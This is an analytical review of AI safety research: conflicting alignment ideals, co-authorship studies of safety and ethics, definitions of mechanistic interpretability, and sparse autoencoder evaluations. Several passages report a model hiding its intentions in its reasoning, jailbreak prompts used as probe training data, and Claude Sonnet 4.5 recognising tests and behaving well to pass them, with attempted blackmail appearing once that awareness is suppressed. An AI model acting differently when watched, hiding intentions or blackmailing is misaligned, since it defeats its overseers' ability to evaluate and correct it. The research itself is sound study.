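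This is a reasonable argument for where to draw the field's boundary, but if all safety agendas aim to reduce harm, that aim can't be used to tell them apart. Applying the definition also requires knowing what a project is for. When a company fine-tunes a model to follow instructions, it usually does so both to prevent accidents and because customers will pay for it.

A common aim also doesn't guarantee that projects help each other. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, argue that the word "alignment" covers competing technical priorities, and they distinguish three ideals. Task reliability means that a system does what its developers or users want. Social judiciousness means that a system in use does not create or worsen harmful social trends. Takeover avoidance concerns future systems that might pursue aims of their own and escape human control. The ideals differ in what is to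 be aligned as well as in what it is to be aligned with. Task reliability concerns a measurable behaviour, social judiciousness a deployed system together with its social setting, and takeover avoidance the goals of a much more capable machine.

Their clearest example of a conflict is hallucination, a model's tendency to state falsehoods as fact. Reducing it makes a model more reliable and may slow the spread of misinformation. It also makes the model more competent, which someone who fears an AI takeover may not want without further safeguards. In another example, a developer trains a model so that its written reasoning never looks objectionable. Users are happier, but the model may have learned to hide its intentions.

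Jha and colleagues consider the objection that the ideals rarely conflict in practice. They concede that some techniques, such as filtering the training data, can serve more than one ideal without much harm to the others, but say that anyone who believes the ideals are broadly compatible needs to argue for it. That seems fair, but they need to support their own view too. Their examples show that conflicts can happen, but they leave it to future work to measure how often reducing hallucination also increases the abilities a model would need to scheme. If it hardly ever does, the ideals would mostly be compatible in practice, even though they can conflict in theory.

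They also claim, too strongly, that no single ideal can unify two others if an intervention can advance one while damaging the other. A drug can lower a patient's blood pressure and damage her kidneys, but her doctor still has one aim, her health. Similarly, reducing harm can be the aim of the whole field even when its parts conflict, though researchers would then have to weigh one harm against another.

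These classifications are also not fully independent of one another. Svarc works at Arb Research, which produces the Shallow Review, and the 2024 edition thanks Jha and Bagiński for comments.

### Who writes with whom

Publication records offer a check that doesn't rely on researchers' own accounts of their aims. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tested whether researchers in AI safety collaborate with those in AI ethics, which deals more with fairness, accountability and present harms. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They filtered these using lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then a language model, which left 6,442 papers. They then classified each paper and each author as safety, ethics or mixed, based on the balance of keywords.

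Their main measure is homophily, the share of co-authorship links that join two people from the same group. It came to 83.1 per cent. Whether that indicates a deep divide depends on the share expected by chance.

Suppose a field has 100 co-authorship links, and so 200 places for authors, with safety authors filling 60 per cent of the places and ethics authors 40 per cent. If people chose co-authors without regard to subject, 36 per cent of the links (0.6 × 0.6) would join two safety authors and 16 per cent (0.4 × 0.4) would join two ethics authors. Homophily, the share of links that join two authors from the same group, would then be 52 per cent. If safety authors filled 90 per cent of the places, the same calculation would give 81 + 1 = 82 per cent, so an observed 83 per cent would be little evidence that authors preferred their own group.

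Roytburg and Miller report separate rates of 73.5 per cent for safety authors and 68.2 per cent for ethics authors. These rates imply that the two groups fill nearly equal numbers of places, so the chance level is about half, and the observed figure is far above that. In their own tests, Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels among authors or rewired the links at random, and almost never got a result this high.

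Part of the gap, though, comes from how authors are labelled. An author's label depends on the keywords in her papers, and a joint paper's keywords count for both authors, so their labels will tend to agree even if neither cares about the other's field. An author with only safety papers and an author with only ethics papers cannot have a joint paper. Every link across the divide must therefore involve someone with a mixed record, and 51 per cent of the 4,564 authors in the network have one. So the study's claim that most collaborations join authors "exclusively focused" on one side is too strong.

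A second network in the study avoids most of this problem. It links two papers if they share an author, and labels each paper by its own keywords. Homophily in this network is 71.2 per cent, again against a chance level of about half. This is better evidence of a divide, but the divide it shows is smaller. Even so, people usually write more than one paper on the same subject, so some separation would appear between any two specialities. A comparison figure for, say, machine translation and computer vision would help.

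The best-connected 5 per cent of authors in the study lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. The figure is 86.4 per cent when the labels are shuffled, so nearly all of this concentration comes from the network having hubs, as many networks do. Reachability differs more clearly from chance. Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs are connected, against 21.5 per cent with shuffled labels.

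To address the divide, Roytburg and Miller recommend joint conference tracks, mixed review panels and shared benchmarks. Jha and colleagues cite the same study to support separate pools of reviewers for different kinds of alignment work, arguing that expertise clusters. They describe its measure as citation homophily, although the study deliberately used co-authorship. They are right on the main point, that co-authorship cannot show whether two groups have conflicting aims. Researchers may not write papers together because they disagree, or because they go to different conferences and have never met.

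### Subfields in the conference record

Conference records can also show how the balance among subfields changes. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. The number of safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282, and in 2025 it passed the number of ethics papers. The shares of the main groups changed as follows, with the number of papers in brackets calculated from the published shares and totals.

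| Group of subfields | Share of safety papers, 2020 | Share of safety papers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% (19) | 32.5% (about 417) |
| Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling | 18% (6) | 60% (about 770) |
| Agent foundations | 17.6% (6) | 0.6% (8) |

Silva reads this as a shift from understanding models to attacking and constraining them as chat models came into wide use, and says that agent foundations "almost disappeared". That is correct as a description of shares, but the bracketed figures show that neither interpretability nor agent foundations shrank in output. Interpretability's share fell even though its output grew more than twentyfold. Agent foundations went from six papers to eight at these conferences, while the other areas grew much more.

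The starting point is also unreliable, because Silva warns that shares are unstable in any year with fewer than 50 safety papers, and 2020 had 34. If two of the six agent foundations papers belonged in another group, that agenda's share would drop from 17.6 to 11.8 per cent. Such mistakes are quite possible, since a second language model put 85 per cent of a sample of the papers in the same group as the first model did.

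Silva applied one definition of safety to all six years, taking it from recent agendas and from the safety frameworks of companies that build the most capable models. Under this definition, work on making image classifiers robust to small input changes counts as reliability research, though older safety agendas included it. The 2020 column therefore omits some of what people called safety research at the time.

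Silva's comparison of the two studies shows how much the classification of papers depends on the definitions used. The two collections have 4,317 papers in common. Among these, Silva agreed with 81.1 per cent of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27.3 per cent of their safety labels. Silva classed most of the other papers they had labelled safety as reliability or general machine learning.

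Silva chose the narrow definition to examine what it leaves out. None of the 2,182 safety papers names Black or African-diaspora communities in its title or abstract. The classification rules produce part of this result, as Silva acknowledges, because they assign most work on social bias to ethics. But Silva also recorded each abstract's vocabulary separately from its class, and only 3 of the 254 papers about race described racial harm in safety terms. This supports Harding and Kirk-Giannini's complaint that researchers often work with a narrower idea of safety than the one they would give if asked.

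The most serious gap for young agendas is that main conference tracks exclude workshops, preprints, company reports and forum posts, where new safety work often appears first. In six years of proceedings, Silva found two papers mainly about control. The Shallow Review, which counts preprints and blog posts, lists 22 outputs under control for 2025 alone. The two sources define control slightly differently, but that can hardly explain the whole difference. A funder who relied on conference papers would find little evidence of the control agenda.

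## Mechanistic interpretability: a definition or a community

Interpretability, unlike control, is the subject of many conference papers, but researchers disagree about which of them belong to its best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability. The field is often described by its aim, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives as explaining how trained networks work by uncovering their underlying mechanisms. This description does not define a mechanism. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the community has no common formal definition of a mechanistic description and still relies more on human judgement of experiments than on mathematical principles.

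### The circuits programme

In March 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI published the first of a series of online articles on neural networks that classify images. They made three claims. The first was that the basic units of a network are features, which are properties of the input such as a curve or a patch of fur. Each feature, they claimed, corresponds to a direction in the activations, meaning a particular combination of neuron values. The second was that weights connect features into circuits, small sub-networks whose computation people can understand. In one network, features for windows, wheels and car bodies fed into a feature for cars. The third, universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes the later evidence on universality as mixed.

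The claim about features had a problem from the start, because many single neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers responded by looking for features in combinations of neurons, often with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In Lakatos's terms, they kept the core claim and changed the protective belt around it. Features became something that researchers infer and cannot observe directly, much as Le Verrier inferred his planets.

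Olah coined the name "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output. In *Mechanistic?*, a history of the term, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) write that saliency methods dominated interpretability research on images at the time, but researchers were increasingly sceptical of them. They say the circuits approach was new and important within computer vision.

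### An older field with similar methods

Studying the inside of neural networks was less new in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language. NLP researchers had been publishing analyses of linguistic structure inside networks since at least 2016. They founded a workshop on the subject, BlackboxNLP, in 2018, and in 2020 their main professional body, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), gave the subject a track at its conference.

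One of their standard tools was the probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. They had also learned to distrust it. Without proper controls, many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Even a good probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may never use it.

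In 2021 Olah's group, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models. One of its best-known results concerns attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text. Given the text "ABABA", some pairs of heads, which the group called induction heads, together find an earlier A and predict the B that followed it. NLP researchers had already described individual heads with predictable behaviour, but the group went further by explaining how two of them interact. Saphra and Wiegreffe still largely regard the new work on language as a direct continuation of the older field, done by people who had mostly not read the earlier research.

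### Four uses of one word

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four ways in which researchers use "mechanistic", two technical and two cultural. A hypothetical study illustrates how much these uses differ. Researchers give a language model sentences with singular and plural subjects, record the activations at one layer, and train a linear probe that tells the two kinds apart 95 per cent of the time. In an extended version, they also change the activations along the probe's direction, and the model then writes "are" where it would have written "is".

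| Use of "mechanistic" | What qualifies | Probe alone | Probe and intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Finding causal mechanisms inside the model | No | Yes, for the step tested |
| Broad technical | Describing the model's internals in any way | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Coming from the mechanistic interpretability community | Depends on the authors | Depends on the authors |
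| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research on AI, especially language models | Yes | Yes |

The narrow cultural use of the term gives the oddest results, because two teams could publish the same probe study and get different labels. Saphra and Wiegreffe assign a paper to the mechanistic community if its lead authors entered the field through that community or the alignment community around it, and to the NLP community if those authors have close ties to ACL's interpretability researchers.

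In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in mechanistic interpretability, avoided a strict technical definition and said the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. He counted activation patching as mechanistic. This technique copies activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. He did not count ROME, a method for editing facts in a model, although ROME uses activation patching and he credited its developers with the technique. The community has since taken up saliency methods, which Olah's name for the field was meant to exclude.

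Some researchers want a definition stricter than the narrow technical one. It would require an explanation to trace the whole causal path from input to output, which would exclude most of the field's early work. The work on induction heads, for example, explains one part of the path, but not how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pattern.

### A definition by type of explanation

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) try to define the field by the explanations it produces, regardless of who produces them. They count an explanation of a neural network as mechanistic if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

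A model-level explanation concerns only the network, which turns text into probabilities for what comes next. A chatbot is a larger system that also includes a rule for choosing from those probabilities, and perhaps a search engine or a second model. An explanation that relies on the reasoning a chatbot writes out is therefore not model-level.

An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give an example of an explanation that fails this requirement, in which a pen fell off a desk because a bottle pushed it, and the bottle moved because the aether pushed it. The causes are in the right order, but the aether doesn't exist.

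A causal-mechanistic explanation gives every step from cause to effect. For example, a heated metal rod gets longer because its atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average distance between them. Citing only the law that metals expand when heated would leave out these steps. A falsifiable explanation makes predictions that a test could contradict.

These conditions exclude much of what the community regards as its own work. The ban on gaps appears to rule out induction heads, for the reason just given. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a valid explanation to meet all four conditions, yet they rate explanations from sparse autoencoders as only moderately causal-mechanistic. They also suggest that a theory of why some networks suddenly begin to generalise long after memorising their training data may fail the ontic condition. The theory appeals to the "efficiency" of competing circuits,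 which may be a useful idea for the researcher rather than something that exists in the network.

A defender can answer that the definition applies to finished explanations, and that a probe or a dictionary of features may contribute to one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect work outside their definition to be useful in this way. The definition can then serve as a goal, but it is a poor guide to which papers belong to the field, since most papers supply only parts of an explanation.

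The definition also covers work from outside the community. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, points to researchers in the 1990s who described recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, as finite-state automata. Such an automaton has a fixed list of states and moves between them as it reads each symbol. If its states match real patterns in the network's activations, the description could meet all four conditions, even though it came decades before Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability".

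The first condition of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition also depends on the community, because it reflects what one group of researchers chose to study. They accept that someone could look for step-by-step causes in a whole chatbot, and say it is a "historically contingent fact" that the field settled on models.

### Choosing between two valid explanations

An explanation can meet all four conditions and still be wrong. Two teams studied how networks learn the same algorithmic task and reached contradictory explanations that both looked valid. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore propose a list of explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They draw these virtues from Kuhn, the physicist David Deutsch, and Bayesian and law-based accounts of explanation.

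One of Deutsch's virtues is being hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation E hard to vary if no small change to it would raise the score

log P(data | E) − k(E),

where P(data | E) is the probability that E gives to the observed data and k(E) measures E's complexity. Suppose a patch makes an explanation 5 bits more complex and improves its fit by 3 bits. The score falls by 2, so the original holds up against that patch. If the fit improves by 8 bits, the score rises by 3, and the original was not hard to vary.

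This requirement resembles Lakatos's complaint about programmes that only patch their failures, but it is easier to satisfy because the score uses data that researchers already have. A simple patch can score well without predicting anything new. Lakatos's demand is closer to another virtue on the list, fruitfulness, which is the probability an explanation gives to later data.

By these standards, research on circuits does well on causes but badly on unification. Researchers usually study one circuit at a time and have few general principles for predicting which circuits a network will contain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare cataloguing features to naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how they evolved. They are more hopeful about compact proofs, a method that turns an explanation into a mathematical guarantee of a model's minimum accuracy. A better explanation should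 give a tighter guarantee from a shorter proof. Their preference calls for some caution, because Jaburi has worked on compact proofs and nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

### What was at stake in the name

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn used the term "boundary-work" for the ways scientists mark their own field off from others, especially when authority or money is at stake. One of his cases was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who described science differently depending on which rival he compared it with. Tyndall stressed that science was useful when he compared it with religion, but that scientists sought knowledge for its own sake when he compared it with engineering.

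Mechanistic interpretability went through a similar change. Its researchers could point to a technical difference between their work and saliency methods, but the technical difference from NLP interpretability was much smaller, and Nanda's guide appealed to taste and culture.

The most visible dispute was over credit. After the mechanistic community began publishing at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media that it was reinventing their tools. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, said that one prominent paper had failed to engage with about five years of earlier work. Nanda credited activation patching, for example, to the ROME paper of 2022, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to two papers from 2020. They also found that popular tutorials often start their reading on language models in 2021 or 2022, so newcomers who rely on them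 may never learn of earlier work they should cite.

The mechanistic researchers replied that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field. The induction heads result supports them, but it doesn't excuse missing citations. Both complaints can be true, since a group can repeat a lot of old work and still find something new.

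Charities linked to effective altruism gave millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability, and students were keen to work on it. This gave NLP researchers a reason to use the label for their own work, and it came to cover nearly all interpretability research. Defining mechanistic interpretability by who uses the term is therefore unstable, because grants encourage more researchers to adopt it.

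The name also affected who reviewed the work. Until mid-2023, most of the mechanistic community's research appeared on blogs and forums, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops. Some alignment researchers opposed publishing it because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI progress. When the community submitted work for peer review, it preferred general machine-learning conferences and its own new workshops to ACL's specialist tracks, so its papers were probably less likely to reach a reviewer who remembered the earlier arguments about probes.

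Saphra and Wiegreffe are not neutral, since both have published in the older field, and much of their evidence for the clash is social media posts. But they do credit the newcomers with interpretability's new popularity.

### How the surveys draw the line

The authorship of recent surveys suggests that the social boundary has weakened. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) has 29 authors from companies, non-profit organisations and universities, including Atticus Geiger, lead author of one of the two 2020 papers on activation patching. Saphra co-authored the survey by Barez and colleagues two years after describing the divide.

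The technical boundary is still unsettled. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) defines it with a list of methods. The list includes circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. It excludes experiments that only vary the inputs.

Barez and colleagues use two criteria. The research must engage with a model's internals, and it must support causal claims through interventions. The invented probe study meets both only if it includes its intervention. Barez and colleagues say that tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data does not meet the criteria, but they give it a full section because researchers often combine it with mechanistic work. They mostly leave out causal abstraction, which matches a network to a simpler causal model, though they call it "arguably mechanistic".

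They divide research mainly by goal. They define an orientation as a coherent research programme with its own goals, assumptions and trade-offs, and a method as a procedure that several orientations can use.

| Orientation | Aim | How its researchers measure progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Safety interventions without complete understanding | Performance on proxy tasks |
| Ambitious | A complete causal account of the model | Whether explanations are faithful and let people predict the model's internal activity |
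| Developmental | How abilities and mechanisms form in training | Signs of sudden transitions that match the formation of mechanisms |
| Across time | Predicting and controlling later behaviour from training | Accurate forecasts and effective interventions |
| Introspective | Models that explain themselves | Agreement between self-reports and internal mechanisms |
| Automated | Analysis on a scale people could not manage | Coverage, scalability, robustness and faithfulness |

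The developmental and across-time orientations differ mainly in their goals. Researchers in both compare saved copies of a model from different stages of training, either to explain its development or to steer it. A stricter reader might call them one agenda. Barez and Stella Biderman, who both co-wrote the survey, also have some stake in the list, since each has promoted one of the six orientations.

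Sorting by goal also includes work that does not look inside a model. Pragmatic researchers may use any method that helps, including prompting, and a user can question an introspective model through an ordinary chat window. Barez and colleagues present these as orientations of interpretability in general, which avoids contradicting their two criteria but means that their six orientations do not divide up mechanistic interpretability as they defined it.

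### Goal, method and community

Method is the easiest of the three to check. A referee can see from the paper alone whether the researchers intervened on a model's activations, and so how strong a causal claim they can make. But methods move between fields, so using the same method doesn't make two projects part of the same field. Sparse autoencoders, for example, build on decades of work on sparse coding, including vision research from 1996 that had nothing to do with AI safety.

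What researchers count as progress depends on their goal. Researchers at Anthropic found a steering vector that suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness that it was being evaluated, so they could observe its behavior without that awareness. A pragmatic researcher would call this a success, though an ambitious one could fairly object that it left the mechanism behind the awareness largely unexplained. But the general goal of understanding a model's internals does not distinguish the mechanistic community from the NLP researchers, who had the same goal earlier.

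The community a paper comes from is a bad reason to accept or reject it, but community helps explain what researchers work on next. NLP researchers were publishing on sparse representations by 2018. But the rush of papers on sparse autoencoders came only after Anthropic reported promising results in 2023, because the mechanistic community follows Anthropic's work closely.

Saphra and Wiegreffe foresaw that the alignment community might lose faith in mechanistic interpretability, and that many researchers and some of the funding would then leave while others carried on with the same questions. The agenda would be close to its end if defined by its community, but would merely have fewer people if defined by its goal. A smaller version of this problem arose when sparse autoencoders disappointed some of their leading users and Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed its strategy. Researchers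 then had to decide whether the agenda had failed or only one of its methods had.

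## Sparse autoencoders: a change in what counted as progress

Sparse autoencoders began as an answer to "the challenge of superposition". Olah (2023) wrote in *Interpretability Dreams* that his group at Anthropic was trying to resolve this challenge and wanted to lay a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. Many other researchers took up the work, and for about two years they judged progress mainly by how well the autoencoders did what they were trained to do. Then several groups tried the autoencoders on tasks that simpler methods could also attempt, and the results led one of the field's best-known teams to change how it chose its work.

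### How a sparse autoencoder works

Superposition is a proposed explanation for why some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Under this hypothesis, a network represents each feature as a direction in its activation space. It represents more features than the space has dimensions, which is possible because only a few features are active at a time.

Suppose a layer's activation is two numbers, and the network uses them to represent three features. The direction (1, 0) represents French text, (−0.5, 0.87) represents legal language and (−0.5, −0.87) represents DNA sequences. On a French passage the activation might be (2, 0), which is twice the French direction. But the three directions add up to zero, so (2, 0) is also three times French plus one times legal language plus one times DNA. Both descriptions fit perfectly, but if features are usually inactive, the one with a single feature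 is more likely.

In general, the hypothesis treats an activation x, a list of n numbers, as a sum

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where the f's are feature directions, m is much larger than n, and most of the a's are zero. Researchers can record x, but they know neither the directions nor the amounts. The autoencoder has to estimate both.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard design. An encoder turns x into a list z of m amounts, one for each direction in the dictionary. Each amount is a weighted sum of the numbers in x plus an offset, and the encoder replaces negative results with zero. A decoder then multiplies each dictionary direction by its amount and adds up the results, along with a fixed offset, to get x̂, its reconstruction of x. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to make the average of

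‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

as small as possible. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the amounts multiplied by a number λ that the researchers choose.

In the French example, with λ at 0.1, an encoder that outputs 1.8 for French and 0 for every other feature gives the reconstruction (1.8, 0). The error is 0.2² = 0.04 and the penalty is 0.18, so the loss is 0.22. An encoder that outputs 3 for French, 1 for legal language and 1 for DNA reconstructs the activation perfectly, but its penalty is 0.5, so its loss is 0.5. Training therefore favours the shorter description, even though it leaves a small error.

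Real dictionaries are far larger. Korznikov and colleagues trained some with 73,728 entries, called latents, on a small Google model. That is 32 latents for every number in the activation. Some newer designs drop the penalty and instead limit how many latents can be active at once.

The loss rewards short, accurate descriptions of activations. It doesn't measure whether the model uses the directions or whether a person could make sense of them.

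### Progress measured from inside the method

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers could not check a dictionary against the right answers and used indirect measures instead. For a given number of active latents, they measured explained variance, which is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. They also measured how readable the latents were. A language model writes a description of a latent, such as "legal terminology", from passages that activate it. A model then uses the description to predict which other passages activate the latent, and more accurate predictions give a higher auto-interpretability score.

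By these measures the work went well. In 2023 researchers found interpretable latents in small models, including some for DNA sequences and legal terms, and the method soon scaled to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) reports that the team found designs with lower error at the same sparsity, but could not say what the improvement meant. Zero error would have been wonderful but seemed unrealistic, and nobody knew how much error was too much.

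Readability scores can also mislead. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, describe a pathological autoencoder that would get an excellent score. In round numbers, it has 100,000 latents for activations of 2,000 numbers. Of these latents, 98,000 each detect one particular pair of words, and the other 2,000 carry everything else in the activation. The average score is high because nearly every latent has an obvious meaning, but the 2,000 that carry most of the information are unreadable. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each latent's score by how often it is active, which would lower this autoencoder's score.

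### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025 Smith and colleagues reported a test on a task unrelated to interpretability, detecting harmful user requests. Using Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, they compared probes built from a few latents with an ordinary linear probe trained directly on the activations. They did not expect the latent-based probes to outperform the ordinary probe on familiar data, but thought they might do so on unfamiliar data, because a probe limited to a few readable latents would have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns.

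The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. The team disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. It also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for instance by asking only how many words a dangerous request contained. The unfamiliar set had 3,850 examples from other collections, with different jailbreaks and ways of making prompts harmless.

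The team scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. No single latent could fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fit it and also did well on new examples of the familiar kind, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar data. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half of that gap.

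Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations. The probes' scores fell by 0.0018 on familiar test data and by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. The reconstructions had evidently lost information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar data.

So the team's prediction failed, but the reason is unclear. The dictionary may have lacked the right directions, or harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts, in which case a short list of latents would do badly even with a perfect dictionary. Smith and colleagues came to doubt that even an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe on this task. The comparison was also slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because the team had learned from their latents that only the harmless collection contained questions, and then removed that clue before training either kind of probe. Still, harmful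 intent is the kind of concept a safety team would want to detect, and a linear probe detected it almost perfectly with far fewer resources.

### More data sets and stronger baselines

A single task could have been an unlucky choice, but Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 data sets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines or working out whether one sentence implies another. They focused on conditions where they thought readable latents might help: very little training data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data.

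Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether a practitioner with five ordinary methods would get better results by adding autoencoder probes to the options. For each task, the practitioner would use whichever method did best on validation data, since picking the best of many autoencoder probes by their test results would have overstated their performance. Under normal conditions, the practitioner would choose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test result would get slightly worse. Adding the probes also produced no meaningful improvement with scarce data or unbalanced classes. Validation results are a poor guide when labels are wrong or the test data has changed, so for those conditions the researchers compared single probes directly, and the autoencoder probes again had no overall advantage.

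A feature with a readable description can still represent something narrower than the concept described. A latent for mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes that used each latent's highest value anywhere in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their data sets. When both kinds of probe used only the last word or word fragment, the autoencoder probes had beaten the ordinary ones on only 2.2 per cent of data sets. The new version raised this to 19.6 per cent, but the ordinary probes were still limited to one position. When they too could use the whole text, the autoencoder probes' share fell to 8.7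 per cent, so most of the apparent advantage had come from a weak comparison.

Probing is only one use of an autoencoder, and Kantamneni and colleagues call their result a single data point. They also found that eight successive designs, published between October 2023 and December 2024, brought no statistically significant improvement in probing under normal conditions. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they suggest that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about. That matters more for the agenda than losing any one comparison, because the designers had been improving reconstruction.

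The two probing studies are not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. But both had helped build the method, so they had little reason to want it to fail. Smith and colleagues also cite negative results on steering models and on removing dangerous knowledge from them. A few results favor autoencoders. Google DeepMind mentions a study in which they seemed better at detecting personal information, although they were worse when the data were only in English.

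### Readable features in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked what readability scores measure. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, latents from the random copies got auto-interpretability scores similar to those from the trained models, even though a random copy has learned nothing and can't produce sensible text. The scores dropped to near chance only in a control that represented the same word with different random numbers each time it appeared.

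A sparse autoencoder trained on a random network can score well because language is full of words that appear rarely, and a random network preserves much of that structure. A latent that responds to one word can be described correctly whether or not the network has learned anything. So a high score can be accurate without being evidence that researchers have found something the model learned.

Heap and colleagues found a difference that the scores did not capture. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features, while those in the random copies still responded to only one or a few. The result therefore counts against using average readability as a measure of success, but not against every feature found in a trained model.

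Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder and did not change the language model. In one version they fixed the dictionary directions at random values, in another they fixed the encoder's weights, and in a third they let each direction move only a limited distance from its random start. The partly random versions came close to fully trained ones on the standard measures.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
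|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Readability of latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted changes to the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

"Partly" matters because part of each version was still trained. In the third version, a direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. Training could still add a component as large as 0.6 of the direction's length (since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1), which is a lot in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions. A good score for that version is therefore weaker evidence than a good score for directions that could not move.

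Their other experiment is harder to dismiss because they knew the true features. They generated artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers, from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features, recovered 43 per cent. Real features may be easier to find than randomly chosen directions, so these percentages don't carry over to language models. But the experiment shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well with most of its dictionary wrong, and missing rare features would presumably matter to researchers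 who hoped to expose hidden goals.

### From reconstruction to proxy tasks

Smith and colleagues gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority because of their results. They still thought the method was good at finding things nobody was looking for, such as the stray question marks in their own data, but they thought the field had probably invested too much in it.

By December the team had turned the lesson into a general method for choosing research. A project should start from a goal that matters for the safety of very advanced AI, which the team calls a North Star. Researchers then choose a proxy task, and should ask whether success on it would convince them that they were closer to the goal. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop something more elaborate only if those fail. Researchers can still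 explore out of curiosity, but the team suggests that after about two weeks they look for a task that could prove them wrong.

The team's main example is the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Google DeepMind, Anthropic's usual alignment tests had unexpectedly found a misalignment rate of 0 per cent, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic used a steering vector to suppress the model's awareness of being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, although Google DeepMind's researchers say that in 2024 they would have expected the method to help with this sort of abstract concept.

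The 8 per cent does not measure how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. The vector might have contained concepts related to misbehaviour and so caused some of it, though the Google DeepMind team, which raises this possibility, thinks it unlikely. Several other vectors also stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but did not lead it to attempt blackmail, so the figure depends partly on which vector the researchers used. The zero was clearly misleading, but the correct figure is harder to determine.

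The example also doesn't fully fit the team's advice. Lindsey's group began by asking what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey told the Google DeepMind team that he values objective tasks as a final check but finds them less helpful during the research. He also said he is wary of focusing on them too much.

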